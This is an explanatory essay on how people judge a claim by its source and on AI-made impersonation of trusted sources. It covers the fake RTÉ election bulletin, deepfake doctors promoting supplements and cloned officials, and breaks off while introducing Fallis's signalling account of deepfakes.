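# Impersonation of Trusted Sources and How People Decide Whom to Believe

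## How people judge a claim by its source

Impersonating a trusted source means presenting a message as coming from a real person or institution that did not issue it. Forgers did this for centuries with letters and seals, and AI systems can now do it with a newsreader's face or a doctor's voice. It works because people settle most factual questions by considering who made the claim. How much harm it can do therefore depends on how people ordinarily decide whom to believe, which philosophers and psychologists studied long before convincing fake videos were possible.

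### Testimony and the cost of checking

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything people learn from someone else's word, including everyday facts as well as courtroom evidence, news and expert advice. Battersby points out that people learn even their own date of birth from a trusted source, such as their parents or a birth certificate. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, gives the example of Finland, whose existence most people accept because others vouch for it. Much of this knowledge comes through a trusted intermediary, a person or institution through whom people learn what they cannot check themselves, such as a news anchor, an official or a doctor.

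If two doctors disagree about a vaccine booster, a patient can try to assess the medicine or the doctors. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) sees these as the only two broad options for a layperson when experts conflict. Assessing the medicine requires much of a doctor's training, and nobody has time to acquire that much training in more than a handful of fields. Assessing a doctor takes less time, and a patient who decides that a doctor is sound can rely on that judgment next year for a different complaint. Relying on the doctor in this way is a source-based credibility heuristic, a rule of thumb for accepting or rejecting a claim based on who appears to make it, without weighing the claim itself.

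Philosophers have long disputed whether such a habit is justified. John Locke held that other people's opinions add nothing to our knowledge, even when they are true. Thomas Reid answered that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they are entitled to rely on both dispositions. Tyler Burge defends a modern version of Reid's view, in which a listener may accept what someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons against it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, leaves the dispute open, because on either view facts about the speaker can change whether the listener is justified in believing a claim. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver has some reason to believe these reports, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the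 speaker is wearing a blindfold.

### Trust and vigilance

Epistemic trust is the willingness to accept what someone says as true and relevant without checking it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that such trust could not last without a safeguard. Listeners want true information, but speakers want to produce some effect on them and do best by saying whatever produces it, true or false. If listeners believed everything, speakers with other interests would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people do keep listening, and mostly benefit from it, they must have some way of sorting what they hear. Sperber and colleagues call this epistemic vigilance, the mental habits by which people screen what others tell them for error and deceit.

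"Epistemic Vigilance" compares how people judge what others tell them to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody starts to swerve. On this view, vigilance supports trust and rules out only blind trust.

The argument is partly evolutionary speculation, as its proponents admit, and there is experimental evidence against it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people to learn supposed Hopi vocabulary from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, participants later tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a claim first and reject it afterwards, with effort. But participants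 had little reason to make that effort, because it made no difference to them whether a Monishna was a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments in 2005 with sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. That result favours vigilance, though people may still be careless about claims that do not seem to concern them.

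People can be vigilant about what someone says or about who is saying it. According to Sperber and colleagues, checking content takes fairly little effort because understanding a sentence already calls up related beliefs, and the listener notices if the claim conflicts with them. But checking content often requires judging the speaker too. For example, a listener might believe that Gil is a doctor and then hear from Lucy that Gil is 22. Nobody qualifies as a doctor that young, so the listener must either give up the belief about Gil's profession or trust Lucy less, depending on how good a source Lucy is. Most people have no background beliefs about some subjects, such as the chemistry of a new drug, so they can't check claims about them this way.

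A good informant has to be competent, meaning in possession of the facts, and benevolent, meaning willing to share them honestly with this audience. Both can vary by topic and occasion. Joan may be an excellent guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Ideally, a listener would reassess trust each time, but that takes mental work, and people commonly fall back on a general impression of the person. In a study by Willis and Todorov, participants judged faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings that others made with no time limit. The correlation for attractiveness, which is a matter of looks, was 0.69. These correlations show that the impressions are quick and stable, but not that they are accurate. Research on lie detection has found that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, even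 when they have training or the liar is three years old.

### What a layperson can go on

Plato had already raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig's answer, in the 1980s and 1990s, was that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too bleak, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rival experts:

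1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from further experts;
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

A novice usually cannot tell whether an argument's premises are true, but can see who answers every point and who hesitates. Goldman allows that a speaker who keeps rebutting an opponent, and is never rebutted in return, probably knows more. He also warns that polish can be bought, and that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have plenty of it. Harris adds that the worse a position is, the better its defender may look. A flat-Earther can prepare for a short list of standard scientific arguments, whereas an astronomer must face an unlimited supply of bad ones, some of them new.

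Agreement is also easy to see, since anyone can count heads. Its value depends on something that nobody can see by counting, and here Goldman's treatment is mathematical. Let H be a hypothesis and X an expert who believes it. The weight of X's opinion is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that opinion is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

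A second expert, Y, who agrees with X multiplies this figure by another ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If X believes a claim H, Y's agreement strengthens the case for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If Y is equally reliable and forms an opinion independently, Y's ratio is also 4, and the combined ratio is 16. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y's ratio is 1, and the combined ratio stays at 4 even with a thousand such disciples. Someone who agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if they do so equally often whether X is right or wrong.

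Credentials seem to be the most convenient cue. A title or a certificate on the wall sums up the judgement of many examiners in a form that a patient can read at a glance, and institutions punish those who claim one falsely. But a patient who sees the certificate can't see the examination behind it. Harris notes that phony credentialing bodies exist and that laypeople have far more trouble than experts in telling them from real ones.

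Interests and track records are the hardest cues to judge from a speaker's appearance. Knowing who pays an expert can be very informative, but someone has to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. He thinks track records are perhaps the best evidence a novice can have, because time turns some expert claims into claims that anyone can check. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens and credit whoever predicted it correctly. Weather forecasters build up such a record much faster than historians and climate scientists do.

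Levy agrees that people use criteria like these, and that they are the right ones, but doubts that they help a novice who has no idea whom to trust. For instance, to discount a consensus for lack of independence, a person must know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. This differs between glaciology and computational linguistics, and judging it takes near-expertise. So the criteria mostly extend trust from sources a person already believes to new ones. This works well for people who start with good sources, but those who start with bad ones will end up trusting more bad ones, however carefully they apply the criteria. Levy seems right about contested science, where both sides can cite people with doctorates. The objection is weaker in daily life, where a patient or an account holder usually has one obvious authority and no rival to weigh against it.

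Listeners can weigh an argument to some extent without knowing who is making it. But a credential, a known bias or a record of past success belongs to a particular person or organization, so it helps listeners only after they have worked out who is speaking.

### Competence, benevolence and politics

Goldman asked which evidence a novice ought to use. Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, asks which cues people actually use, starting from a puzzle about climate change. In surveys, greater scientific literacy and a more reflective style of thinking go with greater acceptance of the scientific consensus among liberals, but with less acceptance among conservatives. The surveys therefore don't support the obvious explanation for why many Americans reject the consensus, which is that they know too little or reason badly.

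Levy's explanation is that both groups filter testimony in the same way, by looking for cues of competence and benevolence. Cues of competence help protect listeners from incompetent speakers, and cues of benevolence help protect them from exploitation. Because benevolence is hard to observe, people look for shared values instead. This is reasonable, since someone who shares a listener's values will tend to promote what the listener cares about. But once people's answers to a factual question signal their political allegiance, merely stating the consensus marks the speaker as belonging to the other side. Listeners may then doubt a climate scientist's benevolence because she reports the science, even if they consider her competent.

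Several experiments that Levy collects show how strongly a claim's source can affect how people judge it. Liberals' and conservatives' views of a welfare policy depended much more on which party they thought supported it than on what was in it. Israelis and Palestinians rated the same peace proposal differently according to which side's negotiators had supposedly written it. When conservatives corrected false claims about the Obama health-care law, the corrections worked on both camps, because conservatives were hearing from their own side and liberals were hearing someone concede an unwelcome point.

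On this account, most people defer to a commentator or a friend who defers in turn to somebody else, and whether they arrive at the truth depends on the rest of that chain. Liberals' chains on climate happen to end in large communities of scientists, while conservatives' chains more often end in a few mavericks or in people paid to manufacture doubt. Neither group can see where its chain ends, so Levy calls the liberals epistemically luckier. Sperber and colleagues caution that any link can fail, so confidence in the original source should decrease as the chain gets longer.

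Levy grants that a claim's content also has some influence on whether people believe it, since supporters of free markets have reason to dislike a problem whose remedy is regulation. Levy also offers only a hypothesis about how climate became a badge of group membership, and the historical work has yet to be done. *Believing to belong*, a reply to Levy's account, objects that people sometimes accept what a source tells them even though they think the source is inaccurate, because accepting it is part of belonging to a group. If this is common, some of what looks like misplaced trust is loyalty, and better cues of competence would do little to change it.

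### Names and interfaces

In a classic experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7 per cent of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3 per cent had. Three more articles dealt with antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The students had given their opinions five days earlier in a survey that seemed unconnected with the lecture where they read the articles. They answered again straight after reading, and a third time four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions and read four articles each, giving 244 cases.

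Immediately after reading, the percentage of cases that had moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage that had moved away, was 23.0 when the source was credible and 6.6 when it was not. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 84.0 and 81.5 per cent on a quiz, so distrusting the source made them less likely to accept the material without stopping them from learning it.

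Four weeks later, the gap had gone. Agreement with the credible sources had dropped by 10.7 points to about 12 per cent, and agreement with the others had risen by 7.4 points to about 14 per cent. Hovland and Weiss connected this with the "sleeper effect", an earlier finding that some messages persuade more after a delay. Most students could still name the source when asked, so forgetting alone does not explain the change. They may instead have stopped thinking of the source unprompted when they thought of the topic. The significance test is limited evidence that agreement with the less credible sources really rose, because it compares the two groups' changes with each other, and a steep fall in one group could produce much of that difference.

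The finding about the immediate effect also has limits. The participants were all students at one university, reading what a lecturer had given them. There was no neutral source for comparison, so the experiment cannot separate how much a trusted name helped from how much a distrusted one hurt. The effect also varied a great deal by topic. Oppenheimer's name won over a net 36 per cent of readers and *Pravda*'s won over none, but on the future of cinemas a Hollywood gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine.

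In 1951 the cue was a printed name. A screen supplies many more cues, which *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) sorts by four features of a digital medium: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each feature can set off a mental shortcut for judging credibility. An interview published by Project Information Literacy, a research institute, gives examples. People trust video more than text because of the "realism heuristic", the idea that seeing is believing. A label showing that a bot selected a story triggers the "machine heuristic", the assumption that a machine cannot have a political bias. Signs that many others approve of an item encourage people to follow them. The model identifies cues that may matter, but experiments are needed to measure how much. Many of the cues are properties of the display, so whoever controls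 the display can set them, a problem that the older work could ignore.

### Reliability and authenticity

A thief phones a bank customer from what appears on the screen to be the bank's number. The thief calmly gives the bank's name, mentions a recent purchase, and says that someone is emptying the account and the money must be moved to a safe one at once. The customer believes the call because the bank can see the account, doesn't want to lose the money to thieves, and in fifteen years has never said anything false about the balance. This is sound reasoning about the bank by every test in this section, since the bank is competent, benevolent on this subject, and has an excellent record, but it doesn't establish that the bank is calling.

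The customer's belief depended on two separate judgements, one about reliability and one about authenticity. Reliability is how often the claims a source actually makes are right. Authenticity is whether a message really comes from its apparent source. The customer judged the source's reliability correctly but was wrong to think the message was authentic. The heuristic doesn't separate these judgements because it is based on who *appears* to make a claim.

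The philosophical literature is mostly about reliability. *Misplaced trust in expertise* describes how people came to believe falsehoods about Covid-19 vaccines from figures with every mark of authority, among them the Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier. No one doubted that Montagnier was the one speaking, so the message was authentic but the source was unreliable on the point, the reverse of the bank call. The paper also describes a car owner who takes advice from a mechanic without knowing that he is the usual mechanic's incompetent cousin, filling in for the week. The paper rightly counts this as trust in an unreliable source, but the owner may have judged the usual mechanic correctly and been mistaken about who was giving the advice. The same distinction applies to Plato's pretender, who could be a quack claiming to know medicine, which raises a question about competence, or a stranger claiming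 to be the patient's own doctor, which raises one about identity even if the stranger does know medicine.

Evidence that a source is reliable does not establish that a message is authentic, or the reverse. Another fifteen years of accurate statements from the bank would make the customer consider it more reliable, but would not help the customer identify who is on the line. If anything, it would make the bank more worth impersonating. Without noticing, the customer was relying on the channel, meaning the route by which a message arrives, which here consisted of a number on a display and a manner of speaking. A customer can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who has heard about such thefts and hangs up on the bank's real fraud department has misjudged authenticity too, and misses a true warning from a source that deserved belief.

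## What counts as impersonating a trusted source

A message counts as impersonation if someone presents it as coming from a real person or organisation that did not issue it. A thief who phones someone and claims to be calling from their bank is impersonating the bank. This definition doesn't depend on technology, so a forged letter from a doctor is impersonation, but an AI-generated video that the doctor approved is not, because the doctor issued it.

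The American Medical Association (AMA) uses a narrower test in policy principles it published in April 2026. It wants a ban on AI-made or altered content that uses a doctor's identity without consent to suggest falsely that the doctor endorsed it, wrote it or gave a medical opinion. The ban would apply if the content would probably mislead reasonable patients making decisions about their health. The AMA also holds that employing a doctor does not give an employer the rights to the doctor's digital likeness. So a hospital that made an AI video of one of its surgeons without consent would be impersonating the surgeon, even if the video appeared on the hospital's own website and gave only good advice.

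### Lies, inventions and earned trust

A doctor who lies on her own channel to sell a supplement is not impersonating anyone. The message is authentic, so her patients should think less of her for it. If an impersonator made the video, her patients would be wrong to think less of her, even though the two videos can look identical.

An invented expert has no real counterpart who could come forward and deny the message, and nobody's reputation suffers directly. Viewers judge a stranger in a white coat by what doctors generally look like, so an invented face can be convincing. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people gave higher trust ratings to AI doctor avatars that looked older.

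Some fakes combine an invented person with a real institution. *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes videos of supposed doctors from Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, who lose weight after putting on a patch. One video appears to show the hospital's buildings, with a sign for the "Bermondasy" Wing. The trust told Full Fact that no clinicians by those names worked there. It makes sense to count this as impersonating the hospital, since the videos falsely convey the backing of a real source, which was able to deny it.

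Other fakes show an event and name no source. According to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Utah's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters during the 2025 elections about an AI-generated image of results that someone had posted before the polls closed. A bare table of invented results is a false claim about the count, and adding a broadcaster's logo or the state's seal would also make it impersonation, giving voters who trusted that source an extra reason to believe it.

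The last related case is a person who wins trust under their own name in order to abuse it. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, starts from an influential 1995 analysis by Mayer and colleagues, who found that people deciding whom to trust look for ability, benevolence and integrity. Integrity here means keeping to principles that the truster accepts. To show why integrity matters separately from the other two, Porter imagines two people willing to fetch water for someone thirsty. Jenna would buy a bottle in town, and Steve would rob some tourists. Both are able to get the water and mean well by the person who asked, but most people would rather depend on Jenna.

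A manipulator can fake all of these qualities. According to Porter, the manipulator first convinces people that ignoring some problem would be dangerous, which gives them a reason to look for someone to trust. The manipulator then offers to be that person, usually with a great show of devotion to the truth. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones at one point promised "a strong bias for telling the truth" in his news site's slogan, and the cult leader Keith Raniere called one of his techniques "Rational Inquiry". The manipulator also displays intelligence, goodwill and credentials, and steers followers who want to check the claims for themselves towards material that seems to confirm them. Porter argues that this can deceive reasonably competent people as well as gullible ones.

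Jones's audience knew they were listening to Jones, though they were wrong about how reliable he was. An impersonator uses trust that somebody else has earned instead of winning over an audience.

This affects how to correct the falsehood. Porter thinks fact-checking a manipulator's claims is ineffective, or even harmful, once people trust the manipulator, and proposes "trust undercutting", which tries to reduce that trust. This would be the wrong correction when someone impersonates a doctor, because the real doctor still deserves her patients' trust. Her patients need to hear that she never made the claim, and she is in a good position to tell them.

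### Hijacked accounts, satire and false captions

In January 2024 an intruder took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X and announced that the agency had approved investment funds that hold bitcoin. The agency denied it, then approved such funds the next day. This was impersonation because the agency had not issued the message, even though the account was genuine and the news was only a day early. A message is therefore not authentic just because it came through the source's own channel, although in ordinary life that is usually the best evidence that it is.

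Whether satire is impersonation depends on what counts as presenting a message as somebody else's. An impressionist on stage copies a politician's voice, but the audience knows the words are not being presented as the politician's. Some political stunts work the same way. In Virginia in 2025, a candidate for lieutenant governor debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she had declined all his requests for a debate. People who knew why he was doing it would not have thought she was taking part. But a label or a theatre setting helps only the people who see it, and a clip can easily lose its label when somebody copies it. Under the AMA's principles, a missing disclosure should count towards a finding of deception, which leaves room for a labelled video that still misleads. That seems right. Labelling the original is useful, but whether a clip is satire or impersonation can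 still depend on which copy a person sees.

A real clip with a false caption is harder to classify. Suppose somebody reposts an old video of a mayor ordering an evacuation and captions it "tonight". The mayor did say the words, but this is impersonation because the caption makes the mayor appear to be ordering people to leave tonight. If the caption instead places a video of a flood in the wrong city, it makes a false claim about an event without changing what any source appears to say, so it isn't impersonation.

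A forger can also alter genuine footage of a trusted source to try to destroy viewers' trust in them. TVNewsCheck's *In a new era of deepfakes, AI makes real news anchors report fake stories* describes a real video of the CNN correspondent Clarissa Ward taking cover from rockets near the Israel-Gaza border, to which somebody had added false audio that undermined her reporting. Other forgers exploit viewers' trust, as in a fake clip, described by the same outlet, of the CBS presenter Gayle King promoting a product she had never heard of.

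### The fake RTÉ bulletin

Ireland held a presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025. On the Tuesday evening before, a video that looked like the *Nine O'Clock News* of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, appeared on Facebook. EDMO Ireland, part of a European network that studies disinformation, says the video appeared late that night, after the candidates' debate on RTÉ's *Prime Time*, but RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* reports that it was already circulating during the debate.

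The video copied three real people, according to The Irish Times. The newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin appeared to announce that Catherine Connolly, who was well ahead in the polls, had confirmed her withdrawal "in the last few minutes". Connolly was then shown telling a crowd of supporters, "with great regret", that she was ending her campaign, and someone called out "No, Catherine." Finally, RTÉ's political correspondent, Paul Cunningham, appeared to say that there would be no vote on Friday and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

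Each layer gave viewers a different reason to believe the story. They could recognise the broadcaster by its set and graphics, which the makers had got right. Aidan O'Brien, a researcher with EDMO at Dublin City University, told RTÉ that accurate graphics and correctly pronounced names were very unusual in such fakes. O'Brien took the pronunciation as a sign that somebody with close knowledge of Irish politics and media had made the video. Seeing Ní Bheoláin in her usual place linked the announcement to RTÉ's record of accurate reporting. Connolly had a different sort of authority because, as the candidate, she would know whether she was still standing. Viewers rely on Cunningham to explain what political events mean, and the makers gave him the claim most likely to keep people at home on Friday. The words "in the last few minutes" would have given doubtful viewers a reason why no other outlet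 had the story yet.

Whoever made the video wrote the parts of the newsreader, the candidate and the correspondent, so their agreement gave no further reason to believe it, though a viewer might have counted them as three witnesses. The agreement of Goldman's thousand disciples likewise added nothing to their master's word. Viewers could better judge the video by its content. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, but his name stayed on the ballot paper and the election continued. Anyone who remembered this had good reason to doubt that a withdrawal could cancel the vote.

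The Facebook account that posted the video was called "RTÉ News AI". Barry Scannell, a lawyer who sits on the Irish government's AI advisory council, thought the video so realistic that he looked for the story on RTÉ's website and other news sites. He noticed that the page was an AI account only when he went back to it. Viewers could read the name as a warning or as a new RTÉ service, and people who saw a copy of the video elsewhere may never have seen the name. Meta, which owns Facebook, treated the account as impersonation.

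The video was on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, according to *The Irish Times*. Meta removed the account on the Wednesday, after the *Irish Independent* contacted it, *The Irish Times* reported. Ireland's Electoral Commission told RTÉ that it had also flagged the videos, through a channel agreed with the platforms in advance. The video remained on X, which said it would label the posts as manipulated media, so the Facebook view count leaves out part of the audience. The count also doesn't show how many people believed the video. Some commenters dismissed it as fake, while others appeared to take it seriously.

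Connolly won the election with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes. In a poll published the week before, she had 38 per cent and Humphreys had 20, with 18 per cent undecided. She was so far ahead that we can't tell from her victory whether the video lost her any votes. O'Brien and Scannell both thought Meta had responded quickly, and RTÉ suggested that a slower response or a fake closer to polling day could have had a serious effect.

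### Doctors

Whoever made the RTÉ video had nothing obvious to sell, but people who copy doctors usually do. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) identifies several uses for these fakes. *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they include product endorsements, disinformation, engagement farming (collecting views and clicks for their own sake) and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or other private details). Campbell adds that a competitor might use a fake to damage a doctor's reputation. One video can serve more than one of these purposes, since a false claim about a disease is often the first half of an advertisement for a cure.

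Fake endorsements are the best documented kind of impersonation. In August 2025 a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) reports that someone had altered footage of a real conference talk about health inequality so that he seemed to be discussing "thermometer leg", a supposed menopause symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks a leg out from under the blanket. The video ended with a recommendation for a probiotic and a link to buy it. It had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account that carried it. The same account had eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, also talking about the menopause.

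Taylor-Robinson is not an expert on the menopause, and most of those viewers had probably never heard of him. To them he was a confident man with a professional manner at a lectern, hardly different from an invented doctor. His being a real person may have mattered more to anyone who looked up his name, because they would have found a professor of public health. For people who know the person being impersonated, the trust at stake is much more specific. A friend of Taylor-Robinson said his own wife had almost believed the video until their daughter pointed out that it was fake. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reports that fakes of CNN's medical correspondent Sanjay Gupta, which promoted things like a breakthrough cure for Alzheimer's disease, deceived some of his acquaintances.

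The impersonated source can be someone the victim knows personally, such as their own doctor. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) describes Beth Holland, an American with lipedema, a chronic condition that causes an abnormal build-up of fat. She paid 300 dollars for a useless cream after seeing a deepfake of her doctor promote it on Facebook. SmarterArticles is a blog that lists no individual author, so its cases deserve less weight than Full Fact's, which are based on interviews with the people who were impersonated.

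It also describes two fakes layered in the same way as the RTÉ bulletin. In May 2026, a Facebook advertisement in New Zealand showed the television journalist Mike McRoberts interviewing Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon, about a product that could supposedly reverse glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. An Australian fake from December 2024 paired the breakfast host Karl Stefanovic with Jonathan Shaw of the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute, who appeared to call doctors idiots for still prescribing metformin, a standard diabetes drug. In both, the familiar interviewer makes the interview look like news, and the doctor provides medical authority. That matters because many viewers will recognise the presenter but have no idea what the doctor normally looks or sounds like.

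The harm can go well beyond the money spent on a bottle. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve painlessly and permanently, so a patient who stops using prescribed drops on a false specialist's advice may lose sight that they won't regain even if the advice is later corrected.

### Officials and candidates

Impersonating an official can work because people act on official instructions without asking for reasons. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, often to other current or former officials, to get into their personal accounts. That July, the State Department told its diplomats that someone impersonating Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted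 three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. These messages went to a few chosen people, so public view counts and fact-checks would have missed them. The recipients were also experienced and worked in offices where a call from a cabinet secretary is not unusual.

Other fakes copy a politician to incriminate them. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, audio clips circulated in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to talk about rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Listeners didn't need to trust Šimečka to believe this, because people readily accept a damaging admission from someone who seems to have no motive for inventing it, even if they distrust that person. Such a clip fits the definition of impersonation, but it exploits a belief about confessions rather than the politician's credibility. Šimečka's party lost, but as with Connolly's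 victory, we can't tell from the result alone what the fake contributed.

American campaigns have begun to use deepfakes of opponents openly. In New York's 2025 mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted and quickly deleted an AI-generated video that showed Zohran Mamdani eating rice with his hands and portrayed his supporters as criminals. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) names the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, as a notable user of videos that misrepresent candidates. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that after a deepfake advertisement about Senator Jon Ossoff, his campaign pledged to avoid deepfakes that "misattribute or fabricate words or actions" of opponents. That wording covers more than impersonation, because inventing an opponent's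 actions, as in the video of Mamdani eating rice, is closer to faking an event than to misrepresenting what the opponent has told voters.

Both reports date from March 2026, eight months before the vote. They show that campaigns were using such videos, but not how voters responded. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* covered another warning before the midterms, a report by the security company Check Point that listed impersonation and phishing among the most likely threats. Oregon's secretary of state, Tobias Read, called the rise in new web addresses "something to watch" but said it might be innocent. Campaigns, newspapers and voter groups all register addresses before an election, so the surge is weak evidence that anyone was impersonating election offices.

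### News outlets and talk-show hosts

Someone can impersonate a news organisation by copying its website, without copying anyone's face. From 2022 a Russian operation that researchers named Doppelganger published false articles on sites that copied the layout of newspapers such as *Bild* and *The Guardian*, at web addresses close to the real ones. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses connected with the operation. A cloned page has the paper's familiar masthead, typeface and headline arrangement. The only visible difference may be a few characters in the web address, which few people read.

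Late-night hosts are a less obvious target because they are comedians, but about a quarter of Americans regularly watch their shows, and many get political news from them. WNYC's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* describes fake Jimmy Kimmel monologues that spread in August 2026 while his programme was on its summer break. One, in which Kimmel mocked President Trump's boasts about golf, had more than 230,000 views after three weeks. Jed Rosenzweig, who edits the website LateNighter, pointed to the fakes' odd gestures and unconvincing jokes, and said that Kimmel tends to vanish after about ten seconds while the voice continues over news footage. Earlier clips, made while ABC had Kimmel's show suspended, also drew hundreds of thousands of views, although LateNighter's *AI Clips of Jimmy Kimmel Are Spreading on Social Media* called them technically rudimentary.

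Rosenzweig's explanation is that Kimmel talks about politics on television all the time and real clips appear on social media every day, so a fake "just has to look like one more Jimmy Kimmel clip". This fits the comparison that Sperber and colleagues draw with a crowded street, where pedestrians pay closer attention when somebody swerves. A front-runner abandoning an election three days before the vote was surprising enough that Scannell looked at other news sites, but people expect Kimmel to make fun of Trump. If this is right, high quality matters most when a fake contains surprising news, and a crude fake can succeed if its message is routine. Nobody in these reports tested the idea, but it would explain why the RTÉ video and the Kimmel clips could both find believers despite the difference in workmanship.

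Who gets copied, and for what purpose, seems to vary with the audience. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who analyses deepfakes, said that most of those he had seen of right-leaning hosts were scams, such as a fake Sean Hannity recommending a cryptocurrency. Farid thought the makers of the fake monologues might have ideological reasons or simply want advertising money. The fakes can also harm the host. Trump has repeatedly called for ABC to fire Kimmel, and Rosenzweig worried that invented insults could strengthen the administration's resolve against him.

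### Who has counted, and what

Most figures for impersonation come from people who searched for fakes and counted what they found. The Guardian's *AI deepfakes of real doctors spreading health misinformation on social media* (2025) says that Full Fact found hundreds of videos of doctors and influencers directing viewers to Wellness Nest, a supplement company that denied any connection with the accounts. CBS News, working with the security company ESET, documented more than 100 videos across four platforms in August 2025, according to SmarterArticles. These counts are minimums. They don't show what share of health videos are fake, or whether that share is rising, because nobody counted the genuine ones.

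The Korea Health Promotion Institute, a South Korean public body, examined the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about older people's health from April 2026. 김 (2026) reports in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* that 42 of them used AI, and that 24 of those 42 featured someone falsely posing as a doctor or other expert. Only six of the 100 videos featured a real expert.

That is a striking result for one topic in one country in one month, but it overstates impersonation in the strict sense. Some of the 24 used a made-up expert's name as the channel name, so the total includes invented doctors as well as any copies of real ones. The CBS count also mixes the two. The mixture hardly matters to a patient deciding whether to take a supplement, but it makes both counts a poor guide to how often anyone copies a real source.

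Under-reporting, however, can make impersonation look rarer than it is. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors are probably impersonated more often than people hear, because victims are embarrassed. That is plausible, but Whyte gave no figure, and the AMA is campaigning for new rules. Private calls and messages like those in Rubio's name are even harder to count, because only the recipient can report them.

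Databases of AI incidents don't solve these problems, because a single entry can cover many fakes. The AI Incident Database lists the hundreds of Wellness Nest videos as one incident, and the OECD's monitor has one entry for deepfakes across several midterm campaigns. A rise in incidents could therefore mean that there are more fakes, that more journalists are writing about them, or that editors have started to split up cases they would once have filed together.

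## How imitation weakens a genuine signal

Fake news bulletins make genuine ones weaker evidence, even for a viewer who never sees a fake. The broadcaster may be as accurate as ever, but each genuine bulletin gives the viewer less reason to believe the news than it used to, because a fake might have looked just the same. The philosopher Don Fallis made this argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). It also applies to anything else that identifies a source and that somebody else can copy, such as a bank's phone number.

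In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis counts people's own eyes among the sources they can simply trust. But nobody can be everywhere, so people also rely on recordings. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video partly because it has been expensive and slow to fake, unlike a sketch or a spoken statement. Fallis wanted to know what happens to that trust when faking video becomes cheap.

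### Coral snakes and king snakes

Fallis borrows a definition of information from Brian Skyrms, a philosopher whose theory covers signals between animals as well as between people. As Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, explains it, a signal R carries the information that S if and only if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false:

P(R | S) > P(R | not-S)

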